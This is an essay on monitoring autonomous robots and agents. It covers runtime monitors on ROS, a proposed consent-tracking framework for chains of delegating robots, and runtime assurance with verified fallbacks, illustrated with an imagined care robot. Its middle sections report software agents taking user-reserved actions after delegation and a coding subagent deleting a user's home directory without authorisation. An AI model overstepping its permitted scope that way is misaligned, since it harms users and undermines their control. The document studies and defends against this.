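An enforcement mechanism can also easily be too strict. As Schneider points out, a mechanism that enforces a stricter rule also enforces the looser one, and the strictest rule forbids everything. For example, a care robot that never leaves its dock satisfies the room rule. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, therefore require a mechanism to prevent every execution that breaks the rule (soundness) without terminating any that complies (transparency).

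A monitor cannot enforce every safety property, because some actions are controllable, meaning the monitor can prevent them, while others, such as the tick of a clock, are only observable. Entering the bedroom is controllable if the monitor learns where the robot is going before it enters. But a robot breaks the stop rule if it is still moving when the two seconds run out, and a monitor cannot stop time from passing. A monitor that can only block actions or terminate the program can therefore detect a breach of the stop rule but cannot prevent one.

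A more powerful monitor could insert actions as well as suppress them, as in the models by Ligatti and others that Basin and colleagues mention. If Ms A's robot needs half a second to brake, a monitor with its own connection to the brakes could wait 1.5 seconds after a withdrawal and then, provided the brakes worked, stop the robot if it had not begun to slow down.

A monitor on a care robot could have several responses available:

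- *Allow* the action, as when the robot enters the kitchen at noon.
- *Modify* it, so that the robot brings Ms A her medicine at half the speed.
- *Block* it, so that the bin stays shut but the robot goes on wiping the table.
- *Stop* the robot altogether. This is Schneider's remedy, and it suits programs better than machines that carry soup.
- *Hand over* to a person, so that the robot waits at the bedroom door until Ms A answers.

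The monitor also needs a response to actions that no rule covers, such as crossing the hallway, which Ms A never mentioned. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that handles such cases for software agents, which send emails and read files. Before each action, the monitor uses its rules and the history of events to decide whether to allow or deny it. If the rules yield both answers, the monitor denies the action. If they yield neither, it applies a default that whoever deploys the system must choose. For Ms A, denying by default would leave her pill box in the bathroom, while allowing by default would let the robot do anything she forgot to forbid.

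### Attaching a monitor to a robot

Many robots run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a framework in which separate programs, called nodes, exchange messages. A battery node, for example, can publish its readings on a *topic*, to which any other node can subscribe. A node can also call a *service*, sending another node a request and waiting for the response. Monitoring is fairly convenient because much of what the robot does passes through channels that a monitor can read.

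The ROSMonitoring tool places monitors on those channels. A developer lists the channels in a configuration file, and the tool generates a monitor and reroutes the messages through it. The monitor forwards each message to a separate program, the oracle, which holds the rule and returns a verdict. The developer can set the monitor to log messages for later analysis, publish a warning when a message breaks the rule, or filter out the offending message. Version 2.0 can also monitor services. It checks both the request and the response, so it can refuse a request before the service acts on it.

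Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues tried version 2.0 on part of a firefighting drone's software. One node reads the battery level and publishes a status of healthy above 40 per cent, warning between 30 and 40, or critical below 30. A panel of lights then changes to match. The rules required, for example, that every status agree with the battery reading, and that a request to change the lights follow every change of status within 100 time steps.

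Over ten runs, the simplest version of the monitor frequently gave wrong verdicts. ROS generally keeps messages in order within a topic but not between topics, so a status often reached the monitor before the reading that explained it. Every verdict was correct once the researchers added a sorting step, in which the monitor waits until it has at least one message from every channel and then releases the oldest.

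But sorting caused long delays, while monitoring without sorting added almost none. After the first request to change the lights, the next came only when the battery had fallen to 40 per cent, and messages from the other channels piled up until then. The wait lasted 60 battery messages, or about 2.4 seconds at 25 messages a second. A monitor that waits that long cannot enforce a two-second stop. Sorting can also freeze the robot if the monitor holds back a message that another node must receive before sending the one the monitor is waiting for.

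ROS handles longer jobs, such as driving to another room, as *actions*. A node submits a goal, receives progress reports and can cancel the job. If a monitor blocked an action by discarding the goal, the node that sent it would keep waiting for an answer. If it suppressed the progress reports of a running job, the job would continue unseen. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) extended the tool so that the monitor sends a refusal to the node that submitted a forbidden goal and cancels a job that is already running.

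The researchers tested the refusals on a simulated robot with wheels and an arm. Its navigation and arm software did not take account of each other, so the monitor enforced rules that covered both. One rule was that the gripper must not open while the robot is driving. The robot picked up a box and set off on a five-metre trip, and after two metres a script told it to open the gripper. It dropped the box when run without the monitor, but with the monitor it kept hold of the box and drove on. In a second test, the monitor stopped the arm from unfolding during a drive. Neither the navigation software nor the arm software had to be changed. The same mechanism could presumably refuse a trip to Ms A's bedroom.

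Checking takes time, though. Paltrinieri and Ferrando also ran 76,000 executions of a benchmark, half of them with the monitor, whose jobs were to compute short sequences of numbers. The median slowdown was 6.5-fold, but the jobs themselves took only milliseconds, and with a single pair of nodes the monitor added roughly 5 to 8 milliseconds to each. That delay would be unnoticeable on a two-minute errand. However, a real errand would generate more messages, and the benchmark's oracle approved everything without evaluating a rule.

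Colledanchise and colleagues attached monitors to a robot that runs on a behaviour tree, a program that repeatedly checks conditions to choose the next task. The robot had to drive to a destination, but recharge whenever its battery fell below 30 per cent. One monitor checked that the battery reading never fell below 20 per cent. The other checked that, if the reading dropped to 30 per cent on the way, the robot set off for the charger within a fixed number of time steps. Both were small state machines that read the messages between the robot's components without interfering.

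In simulation, the researchers set the battery to 10 per cent by hand, and the first monitor reported the violation. They then planted a bug that made the robot accept any charge above 20 per cent, and the deadline monitor reported that the robot had not left for the charger in time. Finally, somebody with a joypad kept steering a real humanoid robot, the R1, away from the charger until the battery reading fell to 19 per cent, and the monitor reported this too.

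The joypad test is the best argument for monitoring among these experiments. The robot's program was doing what its designers intended, so an assessor could have studied it line by line without finding the cause of the problem. The monitor caught the violation because it checked the battery reading, so nobody had to predict why the reading might fall. It did not get the robot to the charger, though. All these studies also used staged faults or conflicts, so the results give little idea of how many violations a monitor would miss in a real flat.

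### Warnings before the event

A monitor that has a model of what the robot might do next can sometimes warn of a violation before it happens. In *Predictive Varanus*, Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro (2026) built such a monitor for a rover that inspects a simulated nuclear waste store. The rover visits five waypoints and measures the radiation at each. If the level is orange or red, it must return to the entrance and abort the mission.

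The monitor first checks that the model allows each event at that point, and rejects the trace if it does not. If the event passes, the monitor checks the rule against every future the model still allows. It returns "true" if the rule holds in all of them, "false" if it fails in all of them, and "inconclusive" otherwise. After a red reading, every allowed future ends in an aborted mission, so while the rover is still on its way back, the monitor can report that the mission will not be completed.

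Over 27 runs, the monitor reached its verdicts up to eight events before the outcome became explicit, and took an average of 1.84 milliseconds per event. The eight-event lead came from the rule that the rover visits all five waypoints. Prediction contributed little to it, because an ordinary monitor with three verdicts would also have returned "true" once the rover had visited the last waypoint. The leads that depended on the model were shorter, at two events for the verdict that the rover would fail to complete the mission and one event for the verdict that it was certain to abort.

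Prediction also takes more computing time as the model grows. With an artificial model of 200 states, the monitor needed more than six minutes of preparation and then about 0.7 seconds per event. The predictions hold only if the robot behaves as the model allows, so they do not cover events outside the model, such as a flat tyre. The monitor also does not yet intervene when it predicts a violation, which Ferrando and colleagues leave to future work.

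Prediction would still be useful to Ms A. A monitor that checks only the robot's destination would approve a trip to the bathroom even if the planned route cut through the bedroom. Paltrinieri and Ferrando acknowledge the general problem that an action may comply with the rules when it starts but break them partway through. A predictive monitor with a floor plan as its model could refuse the trip before the robot left if every route to the bathroom passed through the bedroom. If another route avoided the bedroom, the monitor would have to return "undecided", since the robot might take that route.

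### What the monitor takes on trust

Even a monitor that works perfectly checks only the rules it has and the events it receives.

Suppose Ms A withdraws her permission while the robot is still in the bedroom. The room rule covers only entering, so the robot could stay there all afternoon and the monitor would still return "holds" at 20:00. The stop rule makes this worse by requiring the robot to halt within two seconds, while it is still in the bedroom. Somebody has to notice this and write a third rule about leaving.

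The terms in a rule can also be too narrow. Schneider warns that a rule about sending messages must cover every way a program can send one, including ways "buried deep within the bowels of the target". For Ms A's robot, a ban on throwing things away would have to cover the bin, the recycling box, the sink and the open window. In an example from Paltrinieri and Ferrando's own work, a robot that has finished a grasp may still be holding a fixed handle, so a rule that checks only whether the arm is busy would let it drive off.

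Even if the rules are complete, the events a monitor observes may not give it enough information to apply them. Bollig describes a system in which faulty and healthy executions produce the same observations, so no monitor could tell them apart. Similarly, a monitor that cannot identify whose milk carton is whose cannot distinguish binning Ms A's from binning her flatmate's. Schneider adds that the monitor must receive every relevant event and be protected from tampering by the program it watches. Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee for their software agents similarly assumes that the rules faithfully represent what the user wants and that the recorded facts faithfully describe what happened.

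For the room rule, the least certain event is the grant of permission, because no sensor measures permission directly and speech-recognition software has to infer it from what Ms A says. If she says "not the bedroom" and the software misses the first word, the monitor records a permission and the robot goes in. The monitor returns "undecided" while the robot is in the bedroom and "holds" when it docks. Both verdicts are correct for the events the monitor received.

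## The case for verifying consent as well as safety

A monitor can enforce the room rule once someone has turned Ms A's words into an event. Haklidir's proposal concerns what a record of her permission should contain and what happens to that permission when her robot passes a job to another robot.

Haklidir argues that a robot can act safely and still do something nobody agreed to, so a monitor that checks only for hazards will miss it. Philosophers and lawyers have long debated who is to blame when an autonomous machine causes harm. Haklidir focuses instead on the moment before the robot acts, when it can still ask for consent.

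In *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, Singh (2022) had already proposed consent as a way to make software agents behave responsibly at run time. Other researchers had studied consent between one person and one robot. Haklidir adds the delegation chain, in which one robot passes a task, and the authority for it, to another.

### How permission changes from robot to robot

Suppose Ms A also buys a kitchen robot that puts things away and a waste robot that handles rubbish. She tells the care robot to tidy the kitchen. The care robot tells the kitchen robot to clear the worktops, and the kitchen robot tells the waste robot to remove anything past its date. The waste robot bins a yoghurt, gently and without going near anyone. Ms A had forbidden throwing things away, but the waste robot never received that instruction.

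Haklidir calls this *consent chain degradation* and describes four properties that make it worse for robots:

- *Irreversibility.* Some physical actions have no undo. If the waste lorry has already been, Ms A can't get her yoghurt back, or the letter that was underneath it.
- *Decay over time.* Permission that Ms A gave in the morning may not match what she wants in the evening.
- *Lost context.* The waste robot receives an instruction without the conversation that led to it, so it doesn't know that Ms A is saving the yoghurt for a recipe.
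- *Ambiguous scope.* "Tidy" has no sharp edges, and each robot that restates the instruction can interpret it a little differently.

Haklidir presents these as the differences between the problem in robots and the problem in software agents. That contrast seems overstated, because software agents also send emails that nobody can recall, and their permissions also go out of date. Still, Ms A's letter has no backup, whereas a deleted file may have one.

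Nobody has measured consent chain degradation on robots, so the overlap with software is useful. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest measurements. It tested software agents on 600 office tasks in which the user had reserved some actions. For example, the agents had to prepare a batch of payments but not issue them until the user approved. They had the tools to do both, and no attacker tried to mislead them.

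A single agent took a reserved action in at most 1 per cent of tasks. When supervisors divided the work and passed it to subordinates, the average rate across five models was 2.7 per cent with one level of supervision, 11.7 per cent with two and 19.8 per cent with three. The average rate stayed below 1 per cent in networks of equals, so the number of agents probably did not cause the increase.

Something similar happened outside the laboratory in July 2026. Xu and colleagues recount that a user asked a coding agent to clean up one project directory, a request much like "keep the house tidy", and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI confirmed that its GPT-5.6 model had deleted users' files without authorisation, but described these rare deletions as a mistake made in good faith, according to Jucan (2026), in *OpenAI admite că noul său model mai șterge din greșeală fișierele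 utilizatorilor*.

The word "degradation" suggests steady wear, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models it that way. If each handoff loses a share ε of what the user intended, the share lost after k handoffs is

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

so a loss of 3 per cent per handoff adds up to about 14 per cent over five. Under this model, the first of three handoffs would account for about a third of the total loss. But in their three-level hierarchies, Xu and colleagues traced 72 per cent of lost restrictions to the first handoff. Most of the damage happened when the lead agent first restated the task, and the extra levels mainly added agents that were ready to act on the damaged version.

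The choice of subordinates also affected how often teams took unauthorised actions. Teams made up entirely of GPT-5.6 Sol lost the user's restriction in 45 per cent of runs but seldom took unauthorised actions as a result. When the same model led a team of cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano agents, the rate of unauthorised actions in hierarchies rose from 1.0 to 24.9 per cent. A household with one expensive robot directing several cheap appliances would have a similar structure.

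### The consent record

As a remedy, Haklidir proposes the Consent Runtime Verification Framework for Embodied Agents (CoRVE). Its three layers record the scope of consent, track delegation and assess whether an action can be undone.

The record names the person and lists what she has permitted. Ms A's instructions might look like this:

| Field | Ms A's record |
|---|---|
| Person | Ms A |
| Actions | Tidy; fetch medicine |
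| Places | Kitchen, hallway, bathroom |
| Time window | 08:00 to 20:00 |
| Exclusions | Entering the bedroom; throwing anything away |
| May the robot delegate? | No |

Whoever writes the record has to decide whether it covers the hallway, which Ms A never mentioned. The record also introduces a new mistake if the robot treats actions and places as separate lists, because it then allows any action in any place, including tidying the bathroom. Ms A needs one record for tidying and another for the medicine.

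The "no" in the last row is CoRVE's default, and a good one given how much Xu and colleagues' agents lost at the first handoff. With this record, the care robot may not pass the tidying to the kitchen robot, so the yoghurt stays in the fridge unless the care robot bins it itself.

A single yes or no is crude, however, because Ms A might be happy for the care robot to pass the dishes to the kitchen robot but not to involve the waste robot in anything. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a proposal for software agents, distinguishes between full delegation, delegation limited to some actions or resources, and delegation that applies only under stated conditions. The limits and conditions can be combined. CoRVE could use these distinctions without changing its basic design.

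The record also has no field for purpose, whereas Apeiron and colleagues tie each consent to a goal and normally to a commitment to achieve it. They apply their model to a complaint that Facebook stored biometric data from users' photos without consent while offering to suggest tags. In their version, the user authorises Facebook to scan a photo to suggest a tag, but storing biometric data remains forbidden because the consent does not permit it. For Ms A, a purpose field would distinguish opening the bathroom cabinet to fetch her pills from opening it to make an inventory.

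Apeiron and colleagues also give each consent a life cycle. It begins in negotiation and becomes active if both sides agree. An active consent ends when the robot honours or violates it, when it expires unused, or when one side withdraws. Haklidir acknowledges that CoRVE does not yet model withdrawal.

The person field holds only one name, which is a problem in a shared flat. Haklidir suggests extending it to a group and combining the members' answers with a "consensus function", mainly for cultures where people make such decisions communally. Someone would have to choose that function. Requiring everyone to agree would let the flatmate veto Ms A's medicine errand, while requiring only a majority would let Ms A and a visitor consent to the robot reading the flatmate's letters.

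Current AI models also perform worse with groups than with individuals. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models that controlled a simulated household robot in 750 scored episodes. In one kind of episode, the robot asks whether to clear a cup, and the resident replies that the table will have a bit more room now. The robot must treat this as permission to clear only that cup.

The best model from each of several developers passed an average of about 88 per cent of episodes involving ambiguous instructions, implied meaning, and stopping or changing an action when the person changed the request. The average fell to 66 per cent when the robot had to keep track of what different people knew or believed. In separate episodes about managing several people, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 77 per cent. The residents were simulated, and many failures had nothing to do with consent,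 but the results suggest that turning one person's vague instruction into a record may be easier than working out whose permission the record needs.

### Measuring how far the scope has spread

CoRVE's second layer follows the task from robot to robot and compares what each one takes itself to be permitted to do with the original permission:

ScopeCreep = 1 − |Cₙ ∩ S₀| / |Cₙ|

S₀ is the original scope, Cₙ is the scope after n handoffs, ∩ gives the items they share, and the vertical bars count items. The result is 0 if the original permission covered everything the robot now treats as permitted, and 1 if it covered none of it.

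Suppose Ms A has now allowed delegation, and somebody has spelled out her permission as four actions: put away dishes, wipe surfaces, stack papers and fetch medicine. The robots' lists then give these results:

| Robot | What it takes itself to be permitted to do | ScopeCreep |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen robot | Put away dishes, wipe surfaces, stack papers, discard expired food | 1 − 3/4 = 0.25 |
| Waste robot | Wipe surfaces, discard expired food | 1 − 1/2 = 0.5 |

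Both robots have picked up the same single forbidden action, and the waste robot scores twice as high only because it has fewer legitimate jobs. Splitting the kitchen robot's "put away dishes" into plates, cups and cutlery would give it a list of six items, five of them permitted, and lower its ScopeCreep to 0.17 without changing what it may do. The measure shows that something has gone wrong in both cases, but the size of the number means little unless everyone counts actions in the same way. Even then, it gives binning a letter the same weight as wiping the wrong table.

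The formula also conflicts with Haklidir's definition of delegated consent as consent that stays inside the original scope. If Cₙ lies inside S₀, the fraction is 1 and ScopeCreep is always 0. The formula can detect scope creep only if Cₙ is allowed to break that definition.

Xu and colleagues avoid this by separating the rule from the measurement. Their rule is that delegation may copy or narrow the user's authority but never widen it, and they measure the authority that agents actually pass on. CoRVE could do the same by using one symbol for the permission a robot validly holds and another for the permission it acts on, and applying ScopeCreep to the second.

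A system can also try to enforce the rule so that scope never spreads. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) includes a theorem that delegation cannot amplify authority if every handoff may only narrow it and a checkpoint verifies each one. It also cites a technical report on the cA2A system, which checked 5,400 generated delegation chains at about 0.22 milliseconds per handoff. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cautions that narrowing at every handoff is so far an intuition common to a small number of early proposals.

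Agents that are allowed only to narrow a permission tend to narrow it too much. When Xu and colleagues had each agent pass on a policy that the next could tighten but not loosen, unauthorised actions disappeared, but the monitor also blocked up to 54.5 per cent of the calls that the tasks required, because the delegating agents had not foreseen what their subordinates would need. In Ms A's flat, the kitchen robot might arrive with permission to wipe surfaces but not to lift the cups on them. ScopeCreep would still be 0, because it measures only the permissions a robot has gained.

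Xu and colleagues' other defence checked every action against a policy that was derived from the user's original request and kept outside the chain. It reduced unauthorised actions in all six model configurations and lowered the overall task completion rate by only 1.6 percentage points. This supports Haklidir's choice to compare each robot's scope with S₀ rather than with whatever the previous robot passed on.

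### When the robot must ask again

The third layer sorts actions into tiers by how hard they are to undo. An action in the highest tier always requires re-consent, meaning that the robot must ask the person again before it acts. For other actions, Haklidir proposes a severity score:

Γ = α·IR + β·Δt + γ·D + λ·A

IR stands for irreversibility, Δt for the time since the person consented, D for the depth of the delegation chain and A for the ambiguity of the instruction. The Greek letters on the right are the weights of these factors. If Γ exceeds a threshold, the robot must ask for consent again.

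Haklidir works through two cases with a threshold of 0.45. A medication task scores 0.495, so the robot has to ask, while a task involving a pillow scores 0.215, so the robot may go ahead. Both answers seem sensible, but the first is less secure. The medication score is 10 per cent above the threshold, so if every weight were 10 per cent lower, it would fall to about 0.446 and the robot would no longer have to ask. The pillow task's score would have to more than double before the answer changed.

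In Haklidir's household scenario, machines told to keep a house tidy end up disposing of expired items. Each step can look reasonable on its own. CoRVE has several chances to catch the problem, since the first robot may lack permission to delegate, the tracker may find that disposal is outside the original scope, and disposal is irreversible.

In a further scenario, a factory worker agrees to share a bench with a robot arm, and the arm's controller later passes part of the job to a mobile robot that drives behind the worker. Both machines could keep to their speed and force limits even though the worker agreed only to the arm. A consent record is easier to write for a factory than for a kitchen, because a factory can list its machines and tasks in advance. However, CoRVE assumes that the original consent was freely given, and an employee may not be free to refuse.

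### What the score leaves out

Γ has no term for whether the person permitted the action. The table below shows a possible consequence, using invented ratings for Ms A's household. Each of the four factors has a rating from 0 to 1 and a weight of 0.25. The example assumes that Ms A has allowed the care robot to delegate tidying.

| What the robot does | IR | Δt | D | A | Γ | Result at a threshold of 0.45 |
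|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care robot enters the empty bedroom just after Ms A has forbidden it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Goes ahead |
| Care robot bins a visitor's cup just after Ms A has banned disposal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | Goes ahead unless the top tier covers disposal |
| Kitchen robot puts away clean plates at 19:00 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.475 | Asks again |

If the robot relied only on the score, it would enter the forbidden bedroom without saying anything and then interrupt Ms A about the plates. Different weights would change the numbers, but no choice of weights can correct the bedroom score, because every factor in that row is zero.

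The consent record contains the bedroom ban, so an implementer can solve this by checking the record first. The robot would refuse anything the record excludes, ask about anything in the top tier, and use Γ only to decide whether an apparently permitted action needs another question. Haklidir's layers allow this order, but a developer who treated Γ as the final decision would build a robot that ignores prohibitions.

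A weighted sum is also an odd way to handle permission, because a low rating on one factor can make up for a high rating on another. This is reasonable for comparing flats by rent and distance from work. It makes less sense for the cup, because Ms A's having spoken recently and clearly doesn't make disposal any easier to reverse.

Xu and colleagues' monitor checks whether an action matches the permitted scope, and whether the user allows it now, only after later approval, or never. It then applies the strictest result instead of adding the results together. Ms A's robot can wipe the kitchen table because that passes both checks. Crossing a hallway that the record doesn't mention is an uncertain match, so the robot asks first. Entering the bedroom falls under "never", so the monitor blocks it regardless of anything else about the visit.

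People may also want the robot to ask before reversible actions. In *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026), a design study of robotic furniture for older people, participants often wanted explicit confirmation before the furniture closed a drawer or moved, because they worried about surprise and physical risk. But they welcomed help without being asked first when their hands were full or during routines such as taking medication. Whether they wanted to be asked depended a lot on what they were doing at the time, and Γ has no term for that either.

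The time term is also hard to justify, because Ms A already sets a time window for her permission in her record. If she allows tidying until 20:00, it isn't obvious why her consent should be weaker at 19:00 than at 09:00. Apeiron and colleagues hold that consent persists without renewal, and they include no such decay in their model.

As Haklidir could reply, a kitchen changes during the day even if the permission does not, but then the robot should look for the change. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* describes a tool, EffectGuard, that does this for software agents. The paper uses "stale consent" for cases where a person approves a command and its effect later differs because something else has changed. EffectGuard first works out what a risky command would do and asks the person to approve that result. Immediately before execution, it checks that the result still falls within what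 the person approved.

At noon, for example, Ms A might approve emptying a tray of vegetable peelings into the compost. If a visitor puts an earring on the tray five minutes later, the approval no longer applies. If nobody touches the tray, the approval still applies that evening. A robot cannot rehearse an action as exactly as a database can, and it may not see the earring. But comparing the tray with what Ms A approved at least checks for the relevant change, whereas elapsed time is only a sign that something may have changed.

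### From notation to a working robot

Haklidir acknowledges that this work is at an early stage, calling the notation "conceptual scaffolding, not a directly executable specification". The paper includes no prototype or experiment, and as of December 2026 nobody has reported building CoRVE or testing it on a robot. The scores of 0.495 and 0.215 therefore come from worked examples and do not show how well the method performs.

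Haklidir outlines how someone might build it on ROS 2, the current generation of the Robot Operating System. The system would store consent records in a standard linked-data format, and a database shared between the robots would hold the history of each delegation. The irreversibility check would be a condition in the robot's behaviour tree that must hold before an action starts. Haklidir aims to compute Γ within tens of milliseconds for each delegation.

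That target looks achievable for the one-line arithmetic, but interpreting speech and camera images to produce the inputs will probably take longer. According to *Harness Engineering for Physical AI* (2026), ROS 2 has places to declare limits of this kind but treats them as configuration, so someone also has to build the enforcement.

Related designs for robots do not check personal consent. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) proposes a layer that enforces policies on a robot while it runs. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes "runtime admission", in which the robot verifies conditions such as its own health and configuration before it uses a capability. It also treats authority as one of the limits on where a claim about a robot applies. Such a layer could also check a consent record, and adding that check may be an easier way to start than building all of CoRVE.

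The weights and threshold would still need values. Haklidir suggests setting initial values by questioning regulators, clinicians and operators over several rounds, then adjusting them after deployment using the logged answers to re-consent requests. Testing would start with controlled laboratory studies, then move to simulation and then to studies with users.

The logs would be biased, though. They would show how often Ms A said yes when the robot asked, so the system could learn to stop asking about plates, but they would miss the times when the robot should have asked and didn't, unless Ms A noticed and complained. A developer would need another source for those cases, such as having the robot ask about a random sample of low-scoring actions, or reviewing the day's actions with Ms A in the evening. Both would take some of the attention that the threshold is meant to save.

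## The case for certifying the monitor along with the robot

The monitor for Ms A's bedroom rule has four states and responds to four kinds of event, so its whole behaviour fits into a table of sixteen entries. An assessor could check all of them in a morning. The software that decides whether a crumpled receipt is rubbish may be a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can check its behaviour case by case. Some engineers therefore let the complicated software run the robot, add a small monitor that can overrule it, and verify the monitor thoroughly before sale.

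A maker who puts a force limit underneath a learned vision system already does something similar. A monitor extends the idea from forces to places, times and sequences of actions.

### Dividing the robot into layers

Certification often assumes that a system has a finite set of hazards, that engineers can identify them all beforehand, and that the set will not change during the system's life. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, argue that these assumptions become a problem for a domestic robot that learns. They propose treating an autonomous system as three layers, which engineers can verify by different methods:

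- The *reactions layer* contains the feedback loops that keep the arm steady and the wheels on course.
- The *rules layer* contains explicit rules for normal situations, such as Ms A's ban on entering the bedroom.
- The *principles layer* handles situations that the rules did not anticipate, or in which breaking a rule may be right.

Engineers have used mathematical proof to verify control systems and model checking to verify rules. The principles layer is harder to verify. Researchers have model-checked some programs that reason about ethics, but Fisher and colleagues knew of no proposals for testing this layer.

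One of Fisher and colleagues' examples is a home assistant robot that tidies, fetches food and drink, and may eventually monitor its owner's health. The robot might acquire new behaviour after sale, either by learning or because its owner asks for something new. Fisher and colleagues want a mechanism that compares such behaviour with the rules, though they do not specify one. The comparison can happen offline, while the robot is out of service, or online, which requires faster methods.

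Suppose Ms A's robot learns to collect cups as soon as people put them down. The robot could wait in its dock overnight while an offline model checker searches the new routine for any path that ends in the bedroom or at the bin. It could instead start the routine at once while an online monitor examines each step, but it might then have to stop halfway through with a tray full of cups.

A request can also conflict with the rules. If the maker certified the robot to carry only lidded containers and Ms A asks it to bring an open pan, the principles layer determines whether the robot complies. Fisher and colleagues point out that refusing an owner's request over a minor illegality quickly erodes trust.

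The principles layer can conflict with a monitor that overrides it. If Ms A falls in her bedroom, the principles layer might send the robot in to help, and the monitor would block it. The maker could add an exception for calls for help to the monitor's rule, or let the principles layer overrule the monitor. The exception seems better, because otherwise the hardest part of the robot to verify would control the final decision, but somebody has to foresee each exception.

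Fisher and colleagues suggest finding missing rules by looking at how regulators license people for the same work, including what regulators take for granted. A pilot would notice if a wing came off, so no examination covers it, but engineers have to design an autopilot to detect this. Similarly, nobody examines care workers on whether they would read a flatmate's letters.

### Switching to a verified fallback

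Engineers call the general method *runtime assurance*. Its best-known pattern, Simplex, dates to work by the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues in the 1990s. It has an advanced controller that hasn't been fully verified, a simple, fully verified controller, and a switch between them. The advanced controller runs the system nearly all the time. When a monitor detects that the system is getting too close to a violation, the switch gives control to the simple one.

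SOTER is a programming framework that applies this idea to robots. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that SOTER combines runtime assurance with systematic testing, and that its developers tried it on robots running ROS. SOTER also lets the advanced controller resume once the robot is safely clear of the problem. The robot needs a wider margin for switching back than for switching away, or it could keep changing controllers at the boundary.

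On Ms A's robot, the advanced controller would plan routes and tidy, while the fallback would brake gently, hold the load level and wait. This fallback is fairly easy to verify because it doesn't need a map or object recognition. But if Ms A withdraws her permission while the robot is in the bedroom, waiting there is out of scope. The fallback then has to take the robot out, so it needs a map and a way to avoid obstacles such as her slippers. Each added task makes the fallback more like the software it is meant to replace.

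### How early the monitor must act

A fallback is useful only if enough time remains for it to work. A robot travelling at speed *v* towards a doorway at distance *d* will reach it in *d/v* seconds. Before then, the monitor has to detect the problem, the switch has to change controllers, and the robot has to stop. The basic condition is therefore

detection time + switching time + stopping time < *d/v*

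If the robot slows at a constant rate *a*, it stops in time *v/a*. The detection time must include the wait for the next sensor reading, because the robot may turn towards the door just after the last one.

Suppose the robot moves at 0.5 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared, so it stops in 0.5 seconds. The monitor reads the position ten times a second and takes up to 0.1 seconds to process each reading, so detection takes up to 0.2 seconds. Switching takes another 0.1 seconds. The total is 0.8 seconds, in which the robot would cover 40 centimetres at full speed, so the monitor must act while the robot is more than 40 centimetres from the door.

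This condition is cautious, because a robot that is braking steadily covers only half the distance it would cover at full speed. The distance it really needs is

*v* × (detection time + switching time) + *v*²/2*a* = 0.15 + 0.125 = 0.275 metres

An engineer might keep the other 12.5 centimetres as a margin for error. The results change a good deal with the load, the speed and the monitor's delays:

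| Situation | Total time | Distance under the basic condition | Distance the robot really needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty-handed at 0.5 m/s | 0.8 s | 40 cm | 27.5 cm |
| Full glass of water at 0.5 m/s, braking at 0.25 m/s² | 2.3 s | 115 cm | 65 cm |
| The same glass at 0.25 m/s | 1.3 s | 32.5 cm | 20 cm |
| Empty-handed at 0.5 m/s, with messages held up for 2.4 s | 3.2 s | 160 cm | 147.5 cm |

The 2.4 seconds in the last row is the delay that sorting messages caused in Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues' drone test. In the second row, the robot would have trouble reaching the bathroom if the bathroom door were a metre before the bedroom door. The monitor would intervene 15 centimetres before the bathroom door, and the robot could then roll up to half a metre past it. Halving the robot's speed solves this without changing the monitor.

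A person walking towards the robot leaves it less time to stop. If a visitor steps out one metre ahead of a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second and walks towards it at 1 metre per second, they meet in about 0.67 seconds, but the robot needs 0.8 seconds to stop. At 0.2 metres per second, the robot would stop in 0.5 seconds, and they would not meet for 0.83 seconds. The monitor's guarantee therefore depends on a speed limit that the maker sets in the design, which is a strong reason to assess the monitor and the robot together.

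Some actions can't be stopped once they start. Once the gripper opens over the bin, the milk carton is gone. Fisher and colleagues consider runtime verification unsuitable for critical properties whose violation is unacceptable even if detected. That is right for a monitor that only observes, but one that can hold back the command to open the gripper can prevent the violation.

### Whether the proof still applies

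To prove before sale that a robot will behave correctly, engineers need a model of its environment. The safest model allows every combination of sensor reports, but searching it can take a very long time. Engineers can shorten the search by assuming that some combinations won't occur, but those assumptions can be wrong.

Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, deal with this by using one formal description of the surroundings twice. Before deployment, they verify the robot's decisions against a model generated from that description. They also generate a monitor from it, which checks during operation whether the real surroundings still match. Ms A's room monitor checks what the robot does, but this one also checks the assumptions behind the proof.

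Their example is a car's cruise control with four yes-or-no reports: whether accelerating is safe, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking, and whether the driver is accelerating. That gives 16 combinations. They assumed that a driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe, which leaves 10. This cut the search from 4,906 states to 1,677, and the time it took from about 31 minutes to just over 8.

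Ferrando and colleagues then changed the program so that it could no longer override the driver. They wanted to prove that the car would always, eventually, either register safe conditions or brake. This held only under the assumptions, because without them a driver could keep accelerating in an unsafe situation. In a simulator, doing so could cause a crash, and the monitor reported the broken assumption immediately.

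The care robot might rely on a similar assumption. Suppose it measures the weight and temperature of its load when it picks something up, and must travel slowly with anything hot. The maker proves that the robot never carries a hot load at full speed by assuming that the load changes only while the robot is standing still.

| Time | Event | Does the model allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| 16:00 | The robot picks up a cold water bottle in the kitchen | Yes |
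| 16:01 | It sets off down the hallway at full speed | Yes |
| 16:02 | A visitor puts a mug of hot tea on its tray, and the load sensor reports extra weight | No |

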